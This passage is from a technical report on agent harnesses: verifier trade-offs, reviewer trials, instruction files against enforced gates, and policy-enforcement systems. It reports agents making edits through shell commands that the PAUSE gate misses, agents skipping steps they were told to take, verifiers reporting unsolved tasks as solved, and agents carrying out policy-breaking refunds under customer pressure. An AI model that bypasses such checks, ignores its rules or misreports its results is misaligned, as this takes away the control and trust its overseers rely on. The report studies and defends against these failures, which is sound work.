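- *f*, the false-alarm rate, is the share of correct attempts to which the verifier objects.
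- *d*, the breakage rate, is the share of those correct attempts that the agent then breaks.

The verifier can gain only on the 1 − *p* of tasks that would have failed, and it can lose only on the *p* that would have succeeded:

net change = (1 − *p*)·*s*·*r* − *p*·*f*·*d*

The change is positive as long as *p* is below *sr* / (*sr* + *fd*).

Take *s* = 0.6, *r* = 0.3, *f* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.3. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from any trial. For 1,000 tasks, they give the following:

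| | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 300 | 100 |
| The verifier objects | 180 | 60 |
| The agent repairs | 54 | 18 |
| Correct attempts | 700 | 900 |
| The verifier objects | 70 | 90 |
| The agent breaks | 21 | 27 |
| Net change | +33 tasks (+3.3 points) | −9 tasks (−0.9 points) |

The break-even point is 0.18 / 0.21, or about 0.86. The verifier is equally good in both columns, but the stronger agent produces fewer failures for it to catch and more correct work for it to wrongly flag. As a result, the share of its objections that are right falls from 72% at *p* = 0.7 to 40% at *p* = 0.9.

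The break-even point depends only on the ratio of *sr* to *fd*. A perfect detection rate would raise the break-even point from 0.86 to 0.91, and halving the false alarms would raise it to 0.92. If the agent never broke correct work after an objection, *d* would be zero and the verifier's only drawback would be the budget it uses.

Telling the verifier to report only problems it is certain of can reduce false alarms, but it also suppresses some correct objections. A reviewer prompt in *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic code review, excludes style preferences and includes the instruction "If you are not certain an issue is real, do not flag it." An agent then validates each issue. If a strict prompt halves both *s* and *f*, the break-even point stays at 0.86 and the gain at *p* = 0.7 falls from 3.3 points to about 1.7. A strict prompt raises the break-even point only if it removes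 a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct objections.

Repeated reviews raise the false-alarm rate. If a verifier wrongly objects to 10% of correct patches and its mistakes are independent, three reviews will produce at least one false alarm on about 27% of them. In practice the verifier's mistakes probably overlap, which lowers the figure, but a harness that repeats the review until the verifier objects will usually get an objection, even if the patch is correct.

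### A trial of the trade-off

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured both sides of this trade-off with a critic that interrupts an agent during its run. They trained the critic, a small model, on 7,636 steps from earlier runs to predict whether a run would fail. On tasks it had not seen, it reached an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

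When the predicted risk of failure passed 60%, the harness intervened, at most three times per run. One version undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, and the other kept the action and added a warning. Vasudev and colleagues ran both versions with raw and with recalibrated risk scores, making four variants. They tested three models on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several documents, on 30 assistant tasks from GAIA, and on 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. Each result is the average of two or three runs.

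| Benchmark | Model | Success without the critic | With the critic, worst to best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
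| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no variant beat the agent alone, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost 25 to 35 points. The critic clearly helped only Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, where the agent alone nearly always failed. The best variant there gained 2.8 points (p = 0.014), which probably overstates the benefit a little because it is the best result of four.

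The harm came mostly from the interruptions themselves. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57.0% of the time without interruptions, 51.0% when the critic chose the steps to interrupt, and 49.0% when interruptions came equally often but at random steps. All the losses on HotPotQA came from interruptions at the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded immediately. The agent had the right answer but abandoned it and started searching. The wording of the objection also mattered. Replacing the standard warning with a task-specific explanation raised Qwen-3-8B from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax-M2.1 from 36.7% to 24.7%.

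Better predictions of failure would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would gain between 4.0 and 7.7 points on HotPotQA, while running each task twice and always choosing the better result would gain between 6.7 and 11.0. This is a reason to let the agent finish before judging its work. A verifier at the end of a run can't disrupt the agent partway through, and the harness can keep the original patch if the revision is worse. The trial's losses are therefore probably larger than those a final review of a patch would cause.

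Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning on a critic. Because they compare whole runs with and without the critic, they combine *s* and *r* into one recovery rate and *f* and *d* into one disruption rate. In their ALFWorld pilot of 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 10.7% without the critic. The critic rescued about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes. The formula predicts a gain because 10.7% is below the break-even success rate at those values, 18%.

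The predicted gain of 4.7 points necessarily equals the pilot's result, because the rates come from the same runs. The 202-task run is a fairer test. The result for Qwen-3-8B was still in the predicted direction, though the version that undoes the last action gained only 1.1 to 2.1 points. The 56% estimate is also based on very little data, since 10.7% of 50 tasks is about five successes. A disrupted run doesn't always show that the critic did damage, because some agents would have failed on a second attempt anyway.

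### Why an accurate verifier may not help

A predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks, without learning anything about the attempt it is judging. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A predictor that predicts failure on every hard task would catch 90% of the failures and raise a false alarm on 10% of the successes.

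When the agent tries again after an objection, its chance of solving a hard task is still 10%. So *r* is 0.1, *d* is 0.9, and the formula gives a net change of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. A verifier with a detection rate of 0.9 adds nothing here because it objects on tasks that the agent usually fails on the retry too.

Shi and Assunção found much the same in 3,492 public runs of seven models on SWE-bench Verified. A score based only on the share of 16 other models that failed the same issue reached an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that read the agent's first 20 steps reached about 0.62, and reading the steps added nothing measurable once the issue's difficulty and the model were known. These predictors were text classifiers judging unfinished runs, so a reviewer with the finished patch and a shell might do better. Still, the result shows why a verdict is of little use without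 a specific fault. "This patch probably fails" may mean only that the issue is hard, while "`due_label` crashes on a blank date" identifies what the agent needs to repair.

The same problem affects estimates of *r*. An average repair rate measured on easy failures will overstate the gain on the hard failures that remain after the agent improves. The break-even point of a given verifier probably falls as the agent gets better.

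### Fresh sessions and self-review

Song's *Cross-Context Review* tests whether reviewing in a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces in Korean (ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and Song had five errors planted in each. The same model then reviewed each piece three times in each of four ways. The table gives precision (the share of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error), recall (the share of planted errors it found) and F1, which combines the two.

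| Review | What the reviewer received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The piece only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The piece and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, twice | The full history and the earlier review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

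The fresh session clearly beat a repeated review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper reported a significant lead over the single review, but it relied on one run. Song later found that 92% of the findings in a different self-review run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and excluded that run. Including it would make the lead significant.

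The best reviewer missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors. Its precision may be higher than measured, because real faults that Song had not planted counted as wrong findings. An automatic matcher made all these judgements, and nobody audited it by hand.

The self-review trials by Xu and colleagues and by Mohsin and colleagues, described earlier, found no benefit either.

### A different model as reviewer

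A different model might notice errors that both the model that did the work and a fresh session of it overlook. Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 32.3%, but its lead over a fresh session of the original model was not significant. Flash scored 24.0%, below self-review. The original model did best on the code modules (40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4), but GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%).

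The models found partly different errors. One fresh review by the original model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by the original model found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference between those pairs could be chance, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

Other models also raise false alarms of their own. Song classified 9.4% of the other models' unmatched findings as coming from the reviewer's background knowledge. Most of these were claims that some tool or feature doesn't exist. A reviewer that can open the installed package or run the command can check such a claim before reporting it.

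These experiments measure how many errors a reviewer finds, not whether anyone then repairs them. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested review and repair together on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 wrote a draft program. In a separate call, one of the two models read the problem and the draft, without running anything, and returned a final program. Comparing the draft with the final version gives *sr* and *fd* directly, so the table can include the break-even point implied by the counts.

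| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Failures fixed | Correct drafts broken | Implied break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 71% |

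The gains when GPT-5.5 wrote the drafts and the loss when it reviewed Claude's are all statistically significant. As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but broke about one in eight of Claude's correct ones. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding a running median with a new one that failed the tests. How often it rewrote drafts is unknown, but Xiang and colleagues point out that their reviewer always had to output a program, so it never decided separately whether to change anything. They suggest asking for that decision first.

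Review added $0.12 to $0.25 and 29 to 74 seconds per problem. Claude alone cost $0.23 and solved 91.4%, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer cost $0.44 and solved 89.7%. Anyone who can choose between the models would do better to have the stronger one write the program. These problems fit in a single file, so the results don't show how a reviewer handles a patch that affects other files, such as `report.py`.

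### Verifiers in agent harnesses

Pan and colleagues tested a verifier by starting with a basic agent harness and adding one module at a time. They ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort in Codex on a random 125 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 36 from OSWorld, which tests agents on a real desktop computer. With the verifier, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 75.2% to 74.4%, a loss of one task, and the success rate on OSWorld fell from 41.7% to 33.3%, a loss of three. They apparently ran each setting once, so the results don't establish that the verifier did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

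The individual cases are more informative than the totals. On a Django task that the agent solved with the verifier, the verifier reran the relevant tests and inspected the database query that the patched code generated, where the bug appeared. On a SymPy task that the basic agent had solved without help, the verifier reported the problem solved, but the patch failed a hidden test. A verifier can help when it checks something close to the real requirement, but checking a plausible substitute can lead it to approve a wrong patch.

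The module that helped most on SWE-bench Verified was a retry loop, which solved six more tasks and raised the resolve rate to 80.0%. It makes a first attempt, tests it against an explicit condition for success, and tries again only if there is a concrete sign of failure, with a default limit of five attempts. Pan and colleagues don't report false-alarm or repair rates, so their results can't be used in the formula.

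Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness Engineering*, asked instead what evidence the agent leaves behind. They define four levels of support. H0 gives the agent only the task and the repository. H1 adds a list of tools and test commands. H2 adds project notes and a file for tracking progress. H3 adds rules for reproducing the bug, diagnosing the failure and verifying the fix, and a template for a verification report.

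Their one test task is a login page that treats an empty password as wrong credentials, when it should say that a password is required. They ran each level once, and all four produced a working patch, so H3 did not improve the measured success rate. It did add a log of the bug before the fix, a written diagnosis and a report that linked each requirement to a command and its output. The commands tried an empty password, a valid login and a wrong password.

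That kind of report would make a premature claim easier to spot. In the `parse_date` run, the agent would have needed a command beside its claim that nothing else changes, and it had none. However, Zhong and Zhu supplied the commands themselves and graded the patch with the same three. An agent that writes its own list of requirements could leave out the report and still fill in the template perfectly.

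Zhong and Zhu also label each result as verified or unverified, which comes closer to counting unverified submissions than the resolve rate does. But the labels are not very reliable. Zhong and Zhu label the H0 run a verified success, although H0 has no verification rules and the success would be unverified by their own definition. The other verifier trials covered here measured task success or the number of errors found, not unverified actions.

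### Evaluator agents at Anthropic

Developers have built evaluators for longer jobs, where a single agent often produces something incomplete. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), published on Anthropic's engineering blog in March, describes a system that splits the work of building a complete web application among three agents. According to the summary *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications*, a planner turns a short request into a detailed specification, and a generator builds the features in stages. An evaluator then uses the running application through Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, and grades it against set criteria. Its feedback goes back to the generator, and the cycle repeats.

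Rajasekaran used a separate evaluator because agents that graded their own designs consistently overrated mediocre work. He tuned the evaluator to be sceptical, which is easier than making an agent sceptical of its own work.

*How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, an outside account of the post, reports that a single prompt took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three-agent harness took six hours and cost $200. That is about 18 times the time and 22 times the money. The account describes the first result as a decent prototype and the second as something that works. This one comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed, because the harness also added a planner and a longer build, and it gives no success rate over a set of tasks.

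The formula suggests why a sceptical evaluator suits this job better than a routine bug fix. In another invented example, scepticism raises *s* from 0.6 to 0.9 and *f* from 0.1 to 0.4, while *r* and *d* stay at 0.3. If the agent alone succeeds on 30% of tasks, the gain rises from 11.7 to 15.3 percentage points, because there is little good work to spoil. If it succeeds on 90%, the loss grows from 0.9 to 8.1 points.

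### Limiting the damage from a wrong objection

A harness can make false alarms less expensive by asking the reviewer to support every objection with a command that fails, and by keeping the original patch until the revision proves better. In simplified Python:

```python
def review(issue, old_repo, patch, agent, reviewer):
    first = apply(old_repo, patch)
    objections = [o for o in reviewer(issue, first)
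                  if run(o.command, first).failed]
    if not objections:
        return patch
    revised = agent.revise(patch, objections)
    second = apply(old_repo, revised)
    fixed = not any(run(o.command, second).failed for o in objections)
    intact = failing_tests(second) <= failing_tests(first)   # no new failures
    if fixed and intact:
        return revised
    tell_user(objections)
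    return patch
```

For the `parse_date` patch, the reviewer finds `due_label` and returns a command that calls it with a blank date. The command crashes, so the harness sends the objection to the agent. The agent changes `due_label` to handle `None`, the command then prints "no date", and the harness accepts the revision. If the reviewer had objected that ordinary dates no longer parse, its command would have succeeded, and the harness would have dropped the objection without sending it to the agent.

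The reviewer's commands need the same validity checks as reproduction scripts. Some fair objections, such as a confusing function name, can't be demonstrated with a failing command. The harness can show these objections to the user without making the agent act on them. This loop is a sketch that no trial has tested.

The review's effect would be simpler to measure than that of a critic that interrupts the run. The harness can save the patch before and after the review and grade both with the hidden tests, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't affect the comparison. With the illustrative rates and *p* = 0.7, the review changes the result on only 7.5% of tasks, and the 95% interval for the 3.3-point gain would still include zero until the trial reached about 260 tasks. A pilot of 50 tasks would have exposed the collapse of MiniMax-M2.1, but it could not distinguish a small gain from a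 small loss.

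## Choosing between an instruction and an enforced rule

A developer who wants an agent to search for callers before it changes a shared function can either instruct the model to do so or program the harness to refuse the edit until the agent has searched. An instruction takes a minute to write but works only if the model follows it. An enforced rule takes longer to write and may still miss some edits. The same choice applies to most checks, from reading a file to running the tests.

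### Five ways to impose the same rule

The table orders the methods by how far they rely on the model's cooperation, starting with the most reliant.

| Where the rule goes | What it costs to build | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's description | A minute, if the team controls the tool | The model ignores it, or does the job with another tool |
| A file in the repository, such as AGENTS.md | A minute, then upkeep, and tokens on every call | The model ignores it, or applies it where it doesn't belong, such as to a spelling fix |
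| The system prompt | The same, if the team can change the prompt | The same |
| A reminder that the harness adds during the run | A hook that recognises the right moment | It arrives after the edit, or the model carries on regardless |
| A gate that refuses the action | A program, an error message, a retry limit and tests of each | It misses edits made another way, or refuses until the agent stalls |

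*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) found that when instructions in different places conflicted, models followed system prompts, repository files and user requests ahead of tool and skill descriptions. The order of the first three is uncertain because it rests on a pilot experiment.

A reminder can reach the agent at the right time, but the agent may still not follow it. According to Anthropic's release notes, since June 2026 a Stop hook in Claude Code can return its feedback as ordinary context and keep the turn going, whereas the harness used to treat that feedback as an error. A late reminder about `report.py` is still useful because the agent can repair the file, but a reminder is much less useful after the agent has paid the wrong account.

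Two trials described earlier support enforcement. EviACT solved fewer tasks when its checks were only advice, and ECLoop solved fewer when prose replaced its structured conditions.

### How often agents follow written rules

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) tested 2,053 instructions from repository files against commits that agents had made in the same projects. Mean compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were near the mean. Agents followed many of them every time and many others never, so a team has to measure compliance with each of its own rules. The study's scripts examined commits, so they could not be used to check whether an agent had read a function's callers before editing it, which requires the agent's trajectory.

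Full compliance doesn't prove that an instruction works, because the agent might have done the same without it. Huang and colleagues reran tasks with a rule removed to see what agents did by default, then separately scored compliance with rules that went against those defaults. The ordinary scores overstated compliance by an amount that varied with the model. If models almost always read a file before editing it, as one account of Claude Code claims, an instruction to do so will look successful even if it changes nothing.

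Wording also affects compliance. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) found that Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 followed direct instructions 78.0% of the time and conditional ones 64.2% of the time. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference. Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b followed prohibitions less often than direct instructions, and Qwen3-Coder-Next complied less than 1.5% of the time whatever the wording. "Search for callers before editing a function" therefore probably works better than "If a function has callers, read them first". Many inspection rules are conditional, though, and a program can enforce a conditional rule as easily as an unconditional one.

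An agent may skip a first step even when told directly to do it. In some FixedBench runs, agents skipped the reproduction the prompt asked for.

### What instruction files do to success and cost

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled trial covered here. The trial tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The agents attempted the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, whose repositories have no instruction files, with and without a file that the agent's own model had generated. They also attempted 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written such files.

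| Tasks | Instruction file | Change in resolve rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated by a model | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| New tasks | Generated by a model | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| New tasks | Written by developers | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in resolve rate is statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The cost changes are for all four agents combined. With the developers' files, GPT-5.2's cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

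The instruction files did change how the agents worked. Agents that had one ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. But they did not reach the files that needed fixing any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and read it several times, although the harness had already put the text in its input. Gloaguen and colleagues measured success and tool use, but not how often agents made an edit before reading what it depended on, so their results don't show whether the extra reading came in time.

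*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions: no file, the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, and a set of pages that the agent could open when needed. Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs in these conditions, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the trial would have missed a true difference of 30 points more than 40% of the time, so it can't rule out a moderate effect. Khatri's reading of the near misses is more informative. In one, the task needed code that renews a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that retries after a failure, a choice that no fact about the repository would have corrected.

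In one of Khatri's repositories, a line warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes did seem to help. Claude Code started the full suite 3.67 times per run without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt and 1.67 times with the pages available on demand. Its runs were about 24% shorter with the file. The comparison covers only five tasks and is not statistically significant. The line is still a good example of a useful instruction, because the agent can't learn the fact quickly on its own and knows how to act on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for narrow rules that prevent a known failure, provided that the team tests the outcome and cost of each.

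*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found the opposite effect on cost. Agents with a file produced 20% fewer output tokens on average and finished in 130 seconds instead of 163. The token saving came mainly from a few runs that used very many tokens. Khatri notes that this trial used Codex and suggests that results conflict because the tasks on which a file could matter differ between agents, but he had no way to test this.

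### Whether guidance arrives before the first change

A gate with the right condition can still cover the wrong requests. *Before the First Edit?* examined this problem in systems like PAUSE, which blocks the agent's first request to edit a source file and inserts a plan. The paper distinguishes five events: the experimenter assigns a run to the gate, the agent makes a request that the gate covers, the gate fires, the plan reaches the agent, and a source file changes. The public records of PAUSE show when the gate fired and what plan it stored, but not when a file first changed. To detect the first change in its own runs, the study hashed every Python file before and after each action.

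Its first experiment applied 13 prescribed actions to each of three files, one per project, without a live model. The actions included ordinary edits, copying a file over the original, running a line of Python and running a helper script. Of the 39 actions, 24 changed the source.

| Requests that the gate holds | Source changes preceded by guidance, of 24 | Other actions it also held, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
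| File-editor requests | 3 | 6 |
| File-editor requests, and shell commands containing one of nine marker strings | 9 | 9 |
| Every request | 24 | 15 |

The actions were deliberately awkward, so 3 of 24 does not estimate the share an editor gate would catch in ordinary use. They do show how easily a rule based on command text fails. The marker strings came from another system, SI2CA, whose list includes `python -c` but not `python3 -c`. The gate flagged a command that rewrote a file with identical contents but missed a copy command that replaced the file.

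The study then ran 408 live attempts with small Qwen2.5-Coder models. The models changed a Python file in 51 runs on 16 tasks, and the plan came before the first change in all 51. But all of those first changes used the file editor, so the runs never tested changes made another way, which an editor gate would miss. Two of the three rounds also fell short of the study's target of 20 runs with a change. In the middle round of 240 runs, the editor gate delivered a plan in 7 of 60 runs. The gate on every request delivered one in 55 of 60 but used nearly six times as many planner tokens. In eight runs the gate held the action but the planner timed out, so no guidance arrived.

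Public records of PAUSE show that an agent can change files without triggering the gate. With a harness called Pi, the gate never fired in 239 of 500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 35 in SWE-agent and 14 in OpenHands. In 136 of those 239 Pi runs, the final patch still changed an existing Python file. In 128 of the 136, a request to edit one of the changed files had returned an error, almost always because the model sent its edits in the wrong format. In 90, a later shell command appeared to write to the same file. The records don't include file hashes, so most of these writes are probable rather than confirmed. The exceptions are seven runs in which the agent read the same lines immediately before and after the shell command, and the text had changed.

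A gate can also miss edits made with the right tool. In all 19 SWE-agent runs on the pytest project, the agent changed the source through the editor but the gate didn't trigger, probably because its list of source directories contained `pytest/`, while the code is in `src/_pytest/`. PAUSE raised the number of solved tasks by 30 in Pi, 74 in SWE-agent and 84 in OpenHands. Missed triggers may account for some of Pi's smaller gain, but the harnesses also differ in other ways.

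A builder should therefore decide what the gate must guarantee. An editor hook can guarantee a check before the first edit request, but guaranteeing one before the first change requires control over every tool that can write, which in practice means the shell. Blocking every shell command until the check is done is too strict. In the live runs, such a gate stopped `pytest --fixtures`, which only lists information. Separate tools for reading reduce this problem because the harness doesn't need to block them. *ActPlane* (2026) instead enforces rules in the operating system, which can detect a write by a script the agent started even if the command that started it looks harmless.

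### Rules for payments and customer records

Outside programming, the commitment action may be a bank transfer or a change to a booking, and nobody can revert it with `git`. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules on such actions. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions under which it applies) and an enforcement (what happens then). The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the environment or the agent's attempt to finish. A rule that stops a refund until the agent has looked up the order could look like this:

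```
rule @lookup_before_refund
trigger Refund
check !order_looked_up
enforce stop
end
```

The team writes the `order_looked_up` function. AgentSpec offers three enforcements besides `stop`. `user_inspection` asks a person to confirm, `invoke_action` runs another action, such as the lookup, and `llm_self_examine` has a model reconsider. `llm_self_examine` makes the rule depend on the model's judgement again, so it suits cases where no program can decide.

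Agent-C, by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, is built around the order of calls. Its central rule, Before, has this meaning:

∀*t*: (*T*ₜ = *P* and φ₁) ⇒ ∃*t′* < *t*: (*T*ₜ′ = *P′* and φ₂)

*T*ₜ is the tool called at step *t*. Whenever the agent calls tool *P* in a way that meets condition φ₁, it must already have called tool *P′* in a way that meets φ₂. The second condition can compare the two calls' arguments, use the earlier call's output and query the current state of the database. The refund rule, adapted from examples by Kamath and colleagues, becomes:

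```
before(
  refund(order_id=o1, payment=p), True,
  f:get_order_details(order_id=o2),
  o1 == o2 && output(f) != "Error: order not found" &&
  (state(payment_method_same(o1, p)) == true || contains(p, "gift_card"))
)
```

Suppose a customer paid for order 118 by credit card and asks for the refund to go to PayPal.

| Step | What the agent does | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes to refund order 118 to PayPal | It has looked up no order | Refused |
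| 2 | Looks up order 181, another of the customer's orders | None | Runs |
| 3 | Proposes the refund again | The lookup was for a different order | Refused |
| 4 | Looks up order 118 | None | Runs and shows the card payment |
| 5 | Proposes the refund again | PayPal was not the original payment method | Refused |
| 6 | Explains this to the customer, who accepts the card | None | Message sent |
| 7 | Proposes to refund order 118 to the card | None | Runs |

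Agent-C checks each proposed call with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver determines whether the run, with the new call added to the record of earlier ones, can still satisfy the rules. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another, without reporting the refusal. It adds an error message with possible reasons to the model's input only if the attempts run out.

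In the example, the program can compare the payment method with the database without a lookup by the agent. The lookup matters for facts that the program can't judge, such as whether the item in the order matches the customer's complaint. As with reading a file, the rule ensures only that the model has received the record.

Any earlier call satisfies a Before rule, so a rule that requires a test run before submission would accept a run from before the last edit. The harness also needs to check the state, for example by comparing the code's current hash with its hash at the time of the test. Agent-C's After rule could require a confirmation email after every refund, but the harness can't enforce this by refusing a call, because the violation is a call the agent never makes. Agent-C checks such rules when the agent tries to finish and marks the run as ended in error if a call is still missing.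 A stop hook that sends the agent back to make the call would be more useful.

### Compliance, success and overhead

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a model plays the customer. The baseline agent had the same tools, with the company's policy in its prompt. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and utility is the share in which it also completed the task.

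| Model and tasks | Conformance, prompt only | Conformance, Agent-C | Utility, prompt only | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
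| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Conformance is a closer measure of unverified actions than a resolve rate, because it falls when an agent opens an order before confirming the customer's identity. But it is scored per task rather than per action, and other violations, such as refunds to the wrong account, also lower it.

The 100% figures follow from the design, because Agent-C refuses whatever the written rules forbid. They show that the enforcement worked, not that the rules captured everything in the policy. The gains in utility are more interesting, though they partly reflect how utility is defined, since a run that completes the task while breaking a rule scores nothing. Compliance may do little to help an agent complete its task. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's airline results, conformance rose by 30 points but utility by only 1.5, so most of the runs that Agent-C kept within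 the policy still failed. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents avoided every forbidden action in 91.2% of trials on policy-constrained tasks but completed the whole task in only 66.8%.

Enforcement can still prevent a failure. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used short Python checks on tool arguments and database state. It found cases where blocking a forbidden write raised task success because the write would have left the record beyond repair.

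Kamath and colleagues also ran AgentSpec with Qwen3-32B, using rules they wrote themselves. It reached 84.1% conformance and 37.4% utility on the retail tasks, and 79.3% conformance and 38.7% utility on the airline tasks, where its utility was slightly higher than Agent-C's. Some of its failures came from rules about cancelling flights. In Wang and colleagues' own trials, which covered other tasks, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, and the rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for household robots had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%. Rules that a model drafts may therefore be sound but still miss a good part of the danger.

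The difference between a prompt and a gate widened when the simulated customer tried to break the policy. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the policy in its prompt carried out the harmful request 29.4% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 3.9% of the time. With Agent-C, neither model did. In one task, the customer asked for a refund to PayPal and threatened to complain. Claude attempted the refund without Agent-C, but transferred the customer to a person when Agent-C was in place.

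Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds (44%), and AgentSpec increased it to 409 seconds (23%). AgentSpec's checks take milliseconds, so most of the added time probably comes from the extra turns that follow a refusal. With open models, Agent-C can go back to the start of a rejected call instead of prompting the model again, but it can't do this with models behind a commercial interface. When Agent-C ran without this ability, Qwen3-8B's output on retail tasks rose from 359 to 600 tokens per model call, and its utility fell from 42.1% to 36.5%.

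A second model can also act as the gate. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was run through episodes designed to provoke a forbidden call. It made one in 98.5% of episodes when it hadn't been told the policy, and in 14.8% when the policy was in its prompt. General-purpose models that judged fixed proposals let through 10.5% to 16.6%, and a guard trained for the job let through 8.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent could revise its plans and the guards could only accept or reject. Still, putting the policy in the prompt removed most of the violations, and the best untrained guard improved on that by only a few points.

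### What a program can decide

The choice depends first on what settles whether the agent has met the condition.

| Rule | What settles it | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read `dates.py` before editing it | The log of tool calls | Gate |
| The tests passed on the final code | The log and a hash of the code | Gate |
| The refund goes to the original payment method | The database | Gate that queries it |
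| The new code uses no undefined names | A checker run on the result | Automatic check after the edit |
| The customer's complaint justifies a refund | Judgement | Instruction, with a person's approval for large sums |
| The fix suits the project's style | Judgement | Instruction file |

If two people reading the same log could reasonably disagree about whether the agent complied, a model acting as a gate will have trouble too. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators agreed on policy compliance only 65% to 74% of the time. The automatic evaluators, including model judges, matched the human labels less well than a rule that called every run compliant. The study recommends turning each clause of a policy into a condition on individual events in the log, and setting aside the clauses that need interpretation.

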